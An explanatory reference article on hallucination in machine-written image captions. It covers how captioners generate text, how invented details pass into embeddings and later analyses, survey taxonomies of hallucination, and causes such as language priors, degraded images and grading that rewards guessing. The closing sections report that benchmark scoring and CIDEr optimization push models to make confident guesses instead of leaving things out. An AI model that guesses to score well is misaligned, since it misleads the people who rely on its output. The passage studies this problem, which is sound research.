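# Hallucination in machine-written captions and its effects on embeddings and later analysis

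## From image to caption to embedding to result

An image caption is a short text that describes a picture. People used to write nearly all captions, but now vision-language models, which take an image as input and produce text, write them by the hundred million. A model used this way is called a captioner. Researchers and engineers usually convert each caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use it to train another model, search a collection, sort pictures into groups or predict something. Captioners sometimes describe things the picture does not show, which is usually called hallucination. The invented content is as fluent as the rest of the caption, so it enters the embedding as if someone had observed it.

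*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) includes two captions of one photograph that make a good running example. The photograph is from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday pictures with captions by paid workers. The twelve-word human caption describes a girl sitting at a table set with sandwiches and milk. The second caption, about 150 words long, comes from ShareGPT4V, a project that generates long, detailed descriptions. It places the girl in a cozy kitchen, gives her a green shirt and a fork, and lists a bowl of fruit, a plate of vegetables and a striped tablecloth. Near the end it mentions a man on a couch in the background, and his presence is the basis for the last sentence's suggestion of "a family setting, perhaps enjoying a meal together".

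Hirota and colleagues present the long caption as a case of both hallucination and gender bias. They count mentioning a gender absent from the image as gender bias, and the man fits that description because the only other person in the caption is a girl. Some of the other added details may well be true. A twelve-word caption has no room for the color of a shirt, so the shirt could be green even though the short caption doesn't mention it. The long caption also omits the milk, which is a separate fault from hallucination.

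### How a captioner writes

Most captioners consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, an arrangement that *MS-Resampler* (2026) describes as common to otherwise different model families. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains, the vision encoder usually cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector. The projector then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model reads the converted vectors together with a written instruction, such as a request to describe the image in detail, and produces the caption.

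The parts can differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a projector of 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to join a vision encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion. They trained only the projector, and more than 99.9% of the parameters belonged to a model that had learned from text alone. This is an extreme case, because most builders now train the encoder and the language model together on images and text. The largest part is not necessarily the one that recognizes what is in an image. When Lee and colleagues traced a photograph of a dog on grass through the language model's layers, their evidence suggested that the encoder and projector already supply the concept "dog", and that the language model mostly translates it into its own vocabulary.

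The writing itself goes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, give the standard formula. At step *i* the model computes

p(yᵢ | V, T, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token yᵢ given the visual tokens V, the instruction T and every token it has already written. It selects one, often the most probable, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it reaches a stopping point.

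Because of the last term in the formula, the captioner's next word depends on the text it has already written as well as on the image. By the time the ShareGPT4V caption reaches its man on the couch, that text includes some 120 words about a kitchen, a meal and a homely tablecloth. A captioner's language prior is its prediction from the text alone, before it considers the image. Liu and colleagues show the prior's effect on a small scale. They edited a sign from "PULL" to "PULLa", and the models they tested still read it as "PULL".

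### How a caption becomes a vector

A text embedder is a language model trained to turn a sentence or document into one embedding, so that similar texts have similar embeddings. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, ran the whole sequence from image to result in one study. They had five captioners describe 906 photographs, passed these captions and the original human ones through five language models, and used the resulting embeddings to predict the brain activity of people who had looked at the photographs. For a photograph of a freight train, the human caption mentions a train coming down the tracks in the country, while the caption from a model named Molmo describes a black locomotive with a yellow front, blue tanker cars, rusty tracks and overhead power lines. The two captions get different embeddings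 because the embedder receives only the text, not the photograph.

Cosine similarity is the common measure of closeness between two vectors. It compares their directions and ignores their lengths. To calculate it, we multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Suppose an embedding had three entries, tracking food, family and railways. The human caption of the girl might be (4, 0, 0) and the long one (4, 3, 0). Their lengths are 4 and 5 and the sum of products is 16, so the cosine is 16/20, or 0.8. A train caption at (0, 0, 5) scores 0 against both. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, few of which have a meaning anyone could name.

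Real scores are also much less spread out than those in the toy case. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) notes that texts on the same subject, even those with opposite sentiments, typically get cosines within a band only 0.05 to 0.10 wide. A small gap between two scores can therefore correspond to a large difference in meaning, and a high score between two captions is weak evidence that they agree on any particular fact.

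Embedders acquire this geometry mainly through contrastive training. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes this training as pulling the embeddings of paired texts together and pushing dissimilar ones apart. For example, a question might be paired with its answer, with answers to other questions used as mismatches. Most of the 24 embedders in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) are built in a similar way. Their builders start with a BERT-style encoder, a language model that reads a whole text at once. They train it contrastively on large amounts of loosely paired text, then refine it on labeled data. A newer group starts from language models that generate text.

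The same method works across images and text. The best-known result is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder produce outputs in one shared space, so a photograph and a sentence can be compared by cosine similarity. *CapCLIP* (2026), which applies the method to pictures from a swallowable camera, lays out the steps. Each training round takes a batch of images and their captions, embeds them, and fills a table with the similarity of every image to every caption. With photographs of the girl, the freight train and a flower, the table has nine cells, and the three correct pairs lie on the diagonal. Training raises the diagonal relative to the other cells by matching each image to its caption and each caption to its image. No step checks whether a caption is true. If the girl's caption includes a man on a couch, the training pulls her photograph toward that text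 too.

### Why use captions at all

Although CLIP can embed a photograph directly, captioning it first has advantages. The most obvious is that people can read a caption. An engineer who wonders why a search returned a certain picture can find the matching phrase in its caption, but can't read a vector made from pixels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, list settings, including document processing, product recommendation and the long-term memory of AI agents, where captions already stand in for images because text is easy to search and analyze. Text embedders are also very good. Bavaresco and colleagues found that caption embeddings matched people's judgments of which pictures look alike better than features from vision-only models did.

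Yang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost when questions are answered from captions instead of images. They assembled 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions about them, had captioners describe the images, and gave a text-only language model the captions and the questions. Compared with letting the captioners answer while looking at the images, accuracy fell by 9.2 to 16.4 percentage points for strong proprietary models and by about 11 to 32 points for open ones. On scenes meant for robots, the weakest open model in that comparison lost more than 40 points. These figures combine omission and hallucination, since the language model can miss a question because the caption lacks the answer or because it contains a wrong one. The benchmark's scoring separates the two by giving slightly more than the expected value of a random guess for replying that the caption does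 not contain the answer, and nothing for a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues chose this scoring because they consider a caption with less in it better than a misleading one.

Their results also explain why people want long captions. When the prompt changed from asking for a very short caption to asking for a detailed one, the average length rose from 21 words to 317 and scores rose by 33.8% on average. Increasing the length further to 471 words added almost nothing. Moving from something like the COCO caption toward something like the ShareGPT4V one therefore brings a real gain, and cutting captions to twelve words to avoid the man on the couch also loses a lot of true detail.

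### Captions as training targets and captions as data

An invented detail in a caption can do harm in two ways, which call for different evidence. The caption, paired with its image, may be a training target for a model that people later use. Someone may also search or analyze the caption as data about a particular image.

Training on captions used to mean training on alt-text, the text that web pages attach to images. Alt-text is plentiful, but *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes such web captions as typically short, formulaic and noisy. Recaptioning addresses this by replacing or supplementing the original text with generated captions. ShareGPT4V, an early and influential case, used captions from OpenAI's GPT-4V to train its own captioner, which then described 1.2 million images. A later project, DreamLIP, applied the same captioner to 30 million. Any tendency the captioner has to hallucinate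 could have affected captions throughout both sets.

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) works at a larger scale. It filtered 2.9 billion image-text pairs down to 103.8 million images for training image generators, then recaptioned them with several models, including the 7-billion-parameter ShareGPT4V captioner, because a single captioner skews the captions toward its own style. Recaptioning took about 79% of the computing time for the entire dataset. One of the paper's printed examples, a botanical diagram, shows both added detail and an apparent error. The original web text is a textbook heading about roots, stems and leaves, and the generated captions add the pink flower, the soil and the magnified root hairs. But the ShareGPT4V caption has an "intermodal cell" where the caption from Google's Gemini lists the label "Internode".

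Other projects train encoders on generated text. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) used one model to write captions and paragraphs for the training images and a second model to score the paragraphs. It then held the image embeddings fixed and trained only the text side to match them. If a single caption among 100 million pairs adds a man to a photograph of a girl, the error will hardly change what a model learns. A captioner that regularly adds men to kitchens can affect it more, because the same error recurs in thousands of pairs.

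On the data route, each caption has to be accurate for its own image. *Read Before You Use* (2026) tests this on the visual memory of AI systems, which store images to answer later questions. The captioner has to describe each image in three to six sentences, well enough for someone who cannot see it, without knowing what the questions will be. The caption replaces the image in one version of the test and is stored alongside it in the other. A later step can check the caption for invented content only if the image is still there. Without the image, later steps cannot tell a false statement from a true one, and a search for family dinners can return the girl eating alone.

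Whether an addition like the man on the couch changes the final result depends on the embedder and on how the embeddings are used. CLIP's original text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, and Aubin and colleagues found that this limit cuts off most detailed captions. The caption in the running example mentions the man after about 120 words, so truncation removes him, along with the fork and the tablecloth, before the encoder computes anything. An embedder with room for the whole caption encodes him too. Someone sorting photographs into meals and trains will still sort this one correctly, but someone estimating how often children eat with an adult nearby will count it wrongly. If the captioner adds such men equally often to pictures of girls and of boys, the estimate will be too high for both, but a comparison between them may still be roughly right. If it adds them more often to pictures of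 girls, the analysis will find a difference in family life that exists only in the captions.

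## Kinds of hallucination and how surveys classify them

The invented man, the "family setting" and the shirt that may be the wrong color are different kinds of error, and surveys classify such errors in several ways. Some schemes sort them by whether a statement conflicts with the material the model received, its own earlier text or facts about the world. Others sort them by which part of the scene the statement gets wrong. The schemes based on conflict come from research on text-only models and need some adapting to fit captions.

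### Conflict with the source or with the world

Many surveys start from the definitions in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which took them from earlier work. A hallucination is generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, which is the material the model worked from, such as an article, a table or, for a captioner, an image. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may be true. The survey's example is a summary stating that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the article doesn't mention China.

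Ji and colleagues apply the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination to captions, using a photograph of a chest of drawers as an example. A caption that puts a mirror or a football on top of the chest is an intrinsic hallucination because the photograph shows that neither is there. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers is extrinsic because the photograph doesn't show what is inside them.

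Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, considered this pair too narrow for chatbots, which often answer open questions with no source document. They instead separated factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or makes claims that no one can verify against them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the material supplied, or contradicts itself. In one example, a model's summary places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges, although the passage it summarizes places it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. If we treat the image as the supplied material, nearly every caption error falls into the same subtype as the Nile summary, "context inconsistency", so the scheme does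 little to distinguish one caption error from another.

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into three kinds. Input-conflicting text departs from what the user supplied, for instance by changing a friend's name from Hill to Lucas in a summary. Context-conflicting text contradicts what the model wrote earlier, as a long caption would if it called the child a girl in the first sentence and a boy in the sixth. Fact-conflicting text disagrees with world knowledge or can't be verified by it. The word "context" can be confusing here because Huang and colleagues use it for the supplied material, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the model's own output.

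Later work has mostly combined these schemes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps factuality and faithfulness as its main split. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) presents both this split and the one between intrinsic and extrinsic errors, and notes that a factuality error may be either intrinsic or extrinsic. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides faithfulness and factuality errors into 11 types.

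"Extrinsic" has acquired a second meaning. *HalluLens* (2025) redefines it as text inconsistent with the model's training data, and criticizes the survey by Huang and colleagues for conflating hallucination with factuality. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties the term to training data, and Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, ties it to training data or reality. These definitions make sense for a chatbot answering from memory, but they are nearly useless for captions, because the training data normally contain nothing about what is in a new photograph. The older definition works better for captions, and anyone comparing two reported rates of extrinsic hallucination should first check that both use it.

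### Objects, attributes and relations

Surveys of vision-language models mostly ignore world knowledge. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) treats the image as the fact and counts any contradiction between it and the text as hallucination. This removes the distinction between factuality and faithfulness, and the survey sorts errors by content instead. In its example, a model describing a photograph of a man and a bicycle adds a laptop and a small dog that aren't there (object errors), calls the man long-haired (an attribute error) and puts the bicycle in front of him (a relation error).

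Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, use the same three categories, but they count an error as an attribute error only if the model identified the object correctly, and as a relation error only if it got both the objects and their attributes right. They treat wrong counts and wrong actions as attribute errors, although other researchers give these their own categories. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (2025) also uses the three categories, but applies them to a broader notion of misalignment between image and text, of which hallucination is one possible consequence.

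Two newer schemes are for people or programs that mark errors word by word. *HalLoc* (2025) adds a fourth type, scene, for a wrong description of the setting as a whole. To avoid double counting, if an object doesn't exist, it counts only the word for the object as an error, not the object's supposed properties and relations. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the triad with invention (the thing isn't in the image), mischaracterization (the thing is there but the text describes it wrongly), misread text, miscounting and a rarely used "other". The "intermodal cell" in the caption of the botanical diagram looks like misread text.

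Invention and mischaracterization are hard to tell apart in practice. Mickus and colleagues had three annotators label each text, and those two labels were among the main sources of confusion. A caption that wrongly mentions a man reads the same whether the captioner mistook a coat on a chair for a man (a mischaracterization) or there was nothing there (an invention).

Researchers also disagree about whether omissions count as hallucinations. Xu and colleagues count them when the task calls for a complete account of the input, so the missing milk would qualify. Bai and colleagues leave missing objects aside, citing a movie-description contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. Mickus and colleagues also exclude omissions. Keeping the two faults separate is more useful for analysis, since an omission removes evidence from a caption and a hallucination adds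 false evidence.

### The running example under each scheme

The table applies these definitions to the long caption of the girl at the table, with the photograph as the source. It treats the man as absent, as Hirota and colleagues do. Labels for details that may be true are conditional.

| Phrase | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues; Bai and colleagues | Mickus and colleagues |
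|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man on a couch in the background | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Input-conflicting | Object | Invention |
| A fork, fruit, vegetables or a tablecloth, if absent | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Input-conflicting | Object | Invention |
| A green shirt or a striped tablecloth, if the color or pattern is wrong | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Input-conflicting | Attribute | Mischaracterization |
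| A cozy kitchen, if the room is not a kitchen | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Input-conflicting | No clear place | Mischaracterization |
| "a family setting" | Extrinsic | Faithfulness, loosely | Input- or fact-conflicting | No clear place | Invention, if stated outright |
| "perhaps enjoying a meal together" | Intrinsic if "together" includes the man, otherwise extrinsic | Faithfulness, loosely | Input-conflicting | Relation, loosely | Unmarked, because hedged |

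The schemes all count the man as an error, along with any other wrong detail that a person could check by looking. They differ over the last sentence. A girl eating alone in the picture may well have a family in the next room, so the photograph doesn't contradict the family setting. Zhang and colleagues' definitions allow two labels for it. They treat all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting, yet they label a model's answer about a temple as input-conflicting because the supplied text never mentioned that detail. The family setting doesn't fit naturally into the triad either, and *HalLoc*'s scene category suits it better. "Together" is also hard to place in the triad, since Bai and colleagues reserve relation errors for things that are really in the picture.

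Different rules also give different error counts. *HalLoc* counts the man as one error, however much the caption says about him. A scheme that scores each statement separately could count his presence, his seat and his position in the room as three errors.

### Inference, world knowledge and hidden details

Plausible inference causes the most trouble. *Hal-Eval* (2024) defines hallucination as information not explicitly present or implied in the image or the preceding conversation, so an annotator could accept a family setting as implied. Mickus and colleagues are stricter and have annotators mark any factual claim that the image can't verify. They exempt expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like" because they consider hedging desirable. That rule rewards captioners for honesty but protects data users less well, because a keyword search for "meal together" will return the girl's photograph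 whether or not "perhaps" comes first.

One way to judge an inference is to look for the visible evidence behind it. Sandwiches and milk on a table are good grounds for saying that the girl is having a meal. Without the man, the only evidence for a family setting is a child at a table, which fits a school or a friend's house about as well. The inference might be reasonable if the man were there, so a reader who checks the last sentence only against the rest of the caption will find nothing wrong.

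Papers disagree on whether a true statement counts as a hallucination when the source doesn't support it. Suppose the caption had mentioned the milk and added that milk is a source of calcium. Ji and colleagues would call the addition an extrinsic hallucination, though a correct and possibly helpful one. Alansari and Luqman give a similar example, in which a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, a date missing from the reference answer. Huang and colleagues, when they restate the older pair of categories, limit "extrinsic" to statements that neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify, which would exclude the calcium statement. Mickus and colleagues' rule would still count it as a hallucination. For Xu and colleagues, unsupported information is a fault only where the task demands strict adherence to the input.

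Some details in a caption cannot be checked against the photograph. If a caption said that a closed sandwich contained ham, a person comparing it with the photograph could not tell whether this was true. With a checking form that offers only "correct" and "hallucinated", that person would have to guess. Adding a "cannot tell" option lets an analyst compute results with and without such details and see whether including them changes the results.

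A captioner can also be right by luck. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, use the term "procedural hallucination" for output whose statements are all true but which the model reached by faulty reasoning or without support in its training data. In captioning, an example would be a model that writes "green shirt" because green is a common color, and the shirt happens to be green. This does no harm to the data for that photograph, but the same guessing could produce an error on the next one, and comparing the finished caption with the image can't reveal it.

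People can agree that a text contains a hallucination but still disagree about where it begins and ends. In one of Mickus and colleagues' examples, a model had to say what the black sheep in a picture was doing, and answered that it was grazing with its head down. All three annotators labeled the answer a hallucination, but one marked the entire text, another marked two parts of it and the third marked four. Any hallucination rate based on the amount of marked text therefore depends on who marked it.

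### Plausible but unfaithful

A man on a couch is consistent with world knowledge, since people sit on couches and kitchens often adjoin living rooms. A fact-checker who had an encyclopedia but not the photograph would accept the sentence. A caption can describe a plausible scene and still be unfaithful to the particular image.

An output can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief*, the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001, but the model answers 1998, the correct year. The same can happen with images. One of the collections that Mickus and colleagues used consists of photographs of objects with unusual features, including three-legged cats. A caption that gives such a cat four legs would be true of cats in general but unfaithful to the photograph.

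When a caption stands in for an image, researchers use it to answer questions about that image, such as how many people are in it, what they are eating, or whether the cat is injured. A statement that is true of cats in general doesn't answer these questions. Plausible errors are the ones a reader is least likely to notice, and they also remove the unusual cases that a researcher may be looking for. Captions used as data therefore need to be faithful to the image, even where a looser standard would suit someone reading a single caption.

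Some uses of captions don't need the strictest standard for hallucination. Ji and colleagues observe that tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarization and higher in open-ended conversation, where engaging the user also matters. A picture editor searching an archive for a "cozy" scene is better served by the captioner's impression than by a bare list of objects. A sensible compromise is to store impressions and observations in separate fields, so that the editor can search the impressions and an analyst can count only the observations.

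### Random and systematic invention

All the schemes so far classify a statement by comparing it with one source. Someone analyzing 10,000 captions also needs to know how the errors are distributed across the collection, which the surveys mention only briefly. Huang and colleagues, for example, describe a model that summarized news about a "Dr. Kim" and added that he was from South Korea, which they attribute to a learned link between names and nationalities. They also warn that more randomness in word choice raises the risk of hallucination. The nationality error should recur with other people called Kim, while errors from random word choice could turn up anywhere. The ordering below, by pattern, repetition and relevance, is this reference's own.

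The first distinction is whether hallucinations follow a pattern. Let M be the event that a captioner describes a man in an image that has none, and let x be some feature of the image, such as the type of room. The invention is random with respect to x if P(M | x), the probability of M given x, is the same for every value of x, and systematic if it varies. A single caption can't show which it is, so we can't tell from the girl's photograph alone whether the captioner tends to add men to kitchen scenes.

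To find out whether a captioner's errors follow a pattern, researchers have to compare error rates between groups of images. Running the captioner again on the same photograph isn't enough. If it always selects the most probable token, it will write the same caption each time, even if its errors follow no pattern from one image to the next. A captioner that selects tokens partly at random may add nonexistent men to a different set of kitchens on every run, but still make this error more often in kitchens than in gardens.

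Captioners can also differ in how often they repeat the same hallucination. Suppose two captioners each hallucinate 100 times in 10,000 captions. One adds 100 different objects, once each, and the other adds a man 100 times. Their hallucination rates are equal if they mention the same number of objects overall, and Liu and colleagues' triad would label all 200 errors as object hallucinations. But if 500 of the photographs contain a man, and both captioners mention all of those, counting the captions that mention a man gives at most 501 for the first captioner and 600 for the second. The repeated error could still be random in the sense above, if the captioner added a man to 1% of photographs of every kind.

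A hallucination's relevance depends on the analyst's question. Suppose a captioner describes 1,000 photographs of children eating alone in kitchens and 1,000 of children eating alone in gardens, with equal numbers of girls and boys in each set. It adds a man to 8% of the kitchen captions and 1% of the garden captions, at the same rates for girls and boys. An analyst comparing places would find men in 80 kitchens and 10 gardens, a large difference that doesn't exist in the photographs. An analyst comparing girls with boys would find 45 men with each group, which overstates the number of men but correctly shows no difference between the groups.

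Now suppose that girls make up 700 of the kitchen photographs and 300 of the garden ones. The captioner behaves exactly as before, but it adds 59 men to the captions of the girls' photographs and only 31 to those of the boys'. Statisticians call this differential error, because the error rate differs between the groups being compared. Here it differs only because girls and boys were photographed in different places.

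## Why captioning models describe things that are not there

A captioning model may add men who are not there to kitchens more often than to gardens for several reasons. The words it has already written make certain other words likely, whatever the image shows. Its image encoder can detect an object only weakly or mistake it for something else. Training can also reward the model for naming something when the evidence is poor.

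### One decoding step with and without the image

To find out what the image adds at a step, we can compare the captioner's usual next-token probability, p(yᵢ | V, T, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), with the probability it computes without the image, p(yᵢ | T, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁). *BTS* (2026) gets the second probability by deleting the visual tokens from the prompt and running the same network again, at the cost of one extra text-only pass per token. It uses the result as an estimate of the language prior. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the image's contribution to the token:

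c(yᵢ) = log p(yᵢ | V, T, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | T, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

This is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. It is positive if the image makes the token more likely, negative if the image makes it less likely, and zero if the image makes no difference. *MASS* (2025) uses the same comparison to match images with texts and calls it pointwise mutual information, its name in information theory.

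Suppose a captioner has so far written "A girl sits at a table with a sandwich, a glass of milk and a". The photograph shows a napkin but no fork. The numbers below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Next word | Probability without the image | Probability with the image | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| napkin | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.39 |
| spoon | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 |
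| anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

The image makes the napkin four times as likely and the fork 0.75 times as likely. But the fork, at 0.45, is still more probable than the napkin, at 0.40, so a captioner that always selects the most probable word writes "fork". The text alone favored the fork by 6 to 1, so the image would have had to shift the odds by a factor of more than 6 to make "napkin" the more probable word. It shifted them by about 5.3 (4 divided by 0.75).

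A real model's probabilities for two competing words can be about this close. In one generation step shown in *Revisit What You See* (2025), a model given the image assigned "four" a probability of 50.8% and "three" 35.5%. Giving extra weight to one relevant visual token reversed the order, with "three" at 58.3% and "four" at 38.2%.

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) notes that the log-ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. It also found that tokens differ greatly in how much they depend on the image. The first token of an answer and the visually specific words often became much less probable without the image. A long caption can therefore have a high total even if the image contributed nothing to the sentence about the man on the couch.

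Some researchers measure how far the image shifts the whole distribution at a step. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses the average log-ratio, weighted by the probabilities with the image, and interprets it as the information the image adds about the next token. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses a related measure to score how much each token relies on the image. A large shift shows only that the image affected the distribution at that step, not that it supports the word the captioner writes. In the fork example, the weighted average is about 0.32, well above zero, but the captioner then writes a word that the image made less likely.

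The log-ratio also depends on what stands in for "no image", which may be deleted tokens, noise or a blank picture. A word with a positive ratio can still be false. If the encoder mistakes a coat on a chair for a man, the image raises the probability of "man". The ratio can therefore help diagnose why a word is false, since a value near or below zero points to the language prior and a high value points to a visual error.

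### Words that go together

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) made an early version of this diagnosis by comparing captioners' errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one given only the image and one given only the preceding words. In their example, a captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text model's top guesses for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl.

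Rohrbach and colleagues then removed components from one captioner, one at a time. Errors fitted the text model better in the versions that hallucinated more, and the image model better in those that hallucinated less. The simplest version's errors also changed during training, fitting the text model at the start and the image model toward the end. They concluded that captioners learn to write fluently before they learn to use the image.

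The captioners mostly invented objects that would fit the scene. For nearly every captioner, the most common was a dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top". "Kitchen" often came before an invented sink, and "laying" before an invented bed. Captioners also added laptops to photographs of cats and surfboards to photographs of beaches. Some inventions did not fit, such as a bed in a bathroom. For one captioner, the share of captions with at least one invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% when the test photographs showed pairs of objects that never occurred together in the training captions.

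One invention can also lead to another. Rohrbach and colleagues built a version of their captioner that could not name absent objects, and compared its captions with the ordinary ones. The two versions wrote the same words up to the first invention, but the words that followed differed 47.3% of the time. For example, an invented dog led to an invented frisbee. The same thing may have happened in the long caption of the girl. Once the caption contains "man", words that go with a man become more likely, and the caption ends with a family enjoying a meal together. This is one reason to expect more inventions late in a long caption.

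These captioners were small networks trained on COCO that wrote sentences of about nine words. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) still found surfboards, frisbees and kites among the objects that later captioners mentioned but the images did not contain. Modern captioners are trained on far more images, but their language models are also trained on far more text, and the misread "PULLa" sign shows that they can still produce a familiar word when the lettering clearly shows something else.

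Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities each layer of the language model gave to the wrong and right tokens to see where such misreadings arise. Some intermediate layers were more likely than others to favor the right token. Across three benchmarks, layers that attended more to the lettering in the image tended to favor the wrong token less. This correlation doesn't establish that attention caused the difference, but it does suggest that the correct reading can be available inside the model even when it outputs the familiar word.

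### Faint and mistaken visual evidence

A language prior has more influence when the image evidence is weak. In *ClipTTT*, Nath, Das and colleagues (2026) degraded photographs in 15 ways, including blur, noise, fog and heavy compression, and had the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, describe them. Hallucination increased with the severity of the damage. At the highest severity, 55.6% of captions on average contained at least one invented object. Hallucination also varied with the type of damage, with about 21% of the objects mentioned being invented under zoom blur and 13.5% under fog.

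The log-ratio helps explain the result. As a photograph becomes harder to make out, it should contribute less to each token, so the probabilities with the image should move toward those without it. In the fork example, blurring the napkin would raise the fork's probability from 0.45 toward 0.60.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, argue that researchers have blamed hallucination too much on the text side of the model. They asked a LLaVA model ten questions about each of many COCO photographs, of the form "Is there a dog in the image?", and called a photograph hallucinated if the model got any of them wrong. For 500 photographs of each kind, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's embedding of the image and its embedding of a correct human caption. The average was 0.158 for photographs with only correct answers and −0.122 for hallucinated ones.

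This gap is evidence that the model represents some images poorly, but it doesn't show that poor representation causes it to invent things. Cluttered photographs might have both low similarity and many errors. The hallucinated group can also include photographs where the model denied an object that was there, which is closer to omission.

The experiments on the image side are stronger evidence. Changing the images or the image encoder changed the error rate, even with the same questions. The unchanged model answered 84.2% of questions correctly on POPE, a standard test of whether models can tell present objects from absent ones. Adding noise to the images cut this to 73.9%, and shrinking them to 112 by 112 pixels cut it to 75.1%. A weaker image encoder gave 82.2% and a stronger one 86.4%.

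Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the answers also suggested that some visual errors come from misreading the image rather than from a weak visual signal. When the object was absent, the heatmaps were more concentrated for wrong answers than for correct ones, with 6.2% lower entropy. In one example, the heatmap was concentrated on something that looked like the object. These are the errors that would give a false word a positive log-ratio.

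When Xu and colleagues retrained the model to fix its visual errors, its average accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, but the share of long descriptions with an invented object fell only from 50.8% to 49.4%. They attribute the smaller gain to the greater influence of language priors in long texts. Better vision may therefore remove only part of the hallucination in detailed captions.

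### Why a model guesses

In the fork example, the captioner could have ended the sentence after mentioning the milk. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models so often make a specific guess instead. The paper covers language models in general and divides the causes between the two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every training statement is true. They turn the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and test it on an equal mixture of true statements and random plausible errors. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate on this mixture. The bound holds when wrong answers greatly outnumber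 right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning roughly that they match how often it is right.

Birthdays are the main example, because a model can't work them out from patterns in text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Similarly, a model can't work out which objects are on a particular child's table from general knowledge. A captioning model also has a photograph, but where the visual features don't determine what is there, it has little to go on except what children's tables usually hold.

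The second stage adjusts the model to be useful, and the way its answers are graded can encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave some. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, which is one point when t is 0.5. Under the usual grading, naming the fork at a confidence of 0.45 has an expected score of 0.45. With the one-point deduction, the expected score falls to 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.10, so leaving the fork out is better.

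Unlike a student answering an exam question, a captioner can leave out an object without admitting that it is unsure. Whether it learns to do so depends on how training rewards the caption. Rohrbach and colleagues found some direct evidence of this when they tested five captioners before and after training them to maximize CIDEr, a score for resemblance to human captions. The share of captions with an invented object rose for three of them, in one case from 8.4% to 13.6%, stayed the same for one, and fell slightly for another. They suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalize invented objects enough. A caption that gets most of its words right can score well even if it mentions a fork that isn't in the image.

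### Descriptions of images that no one supplied

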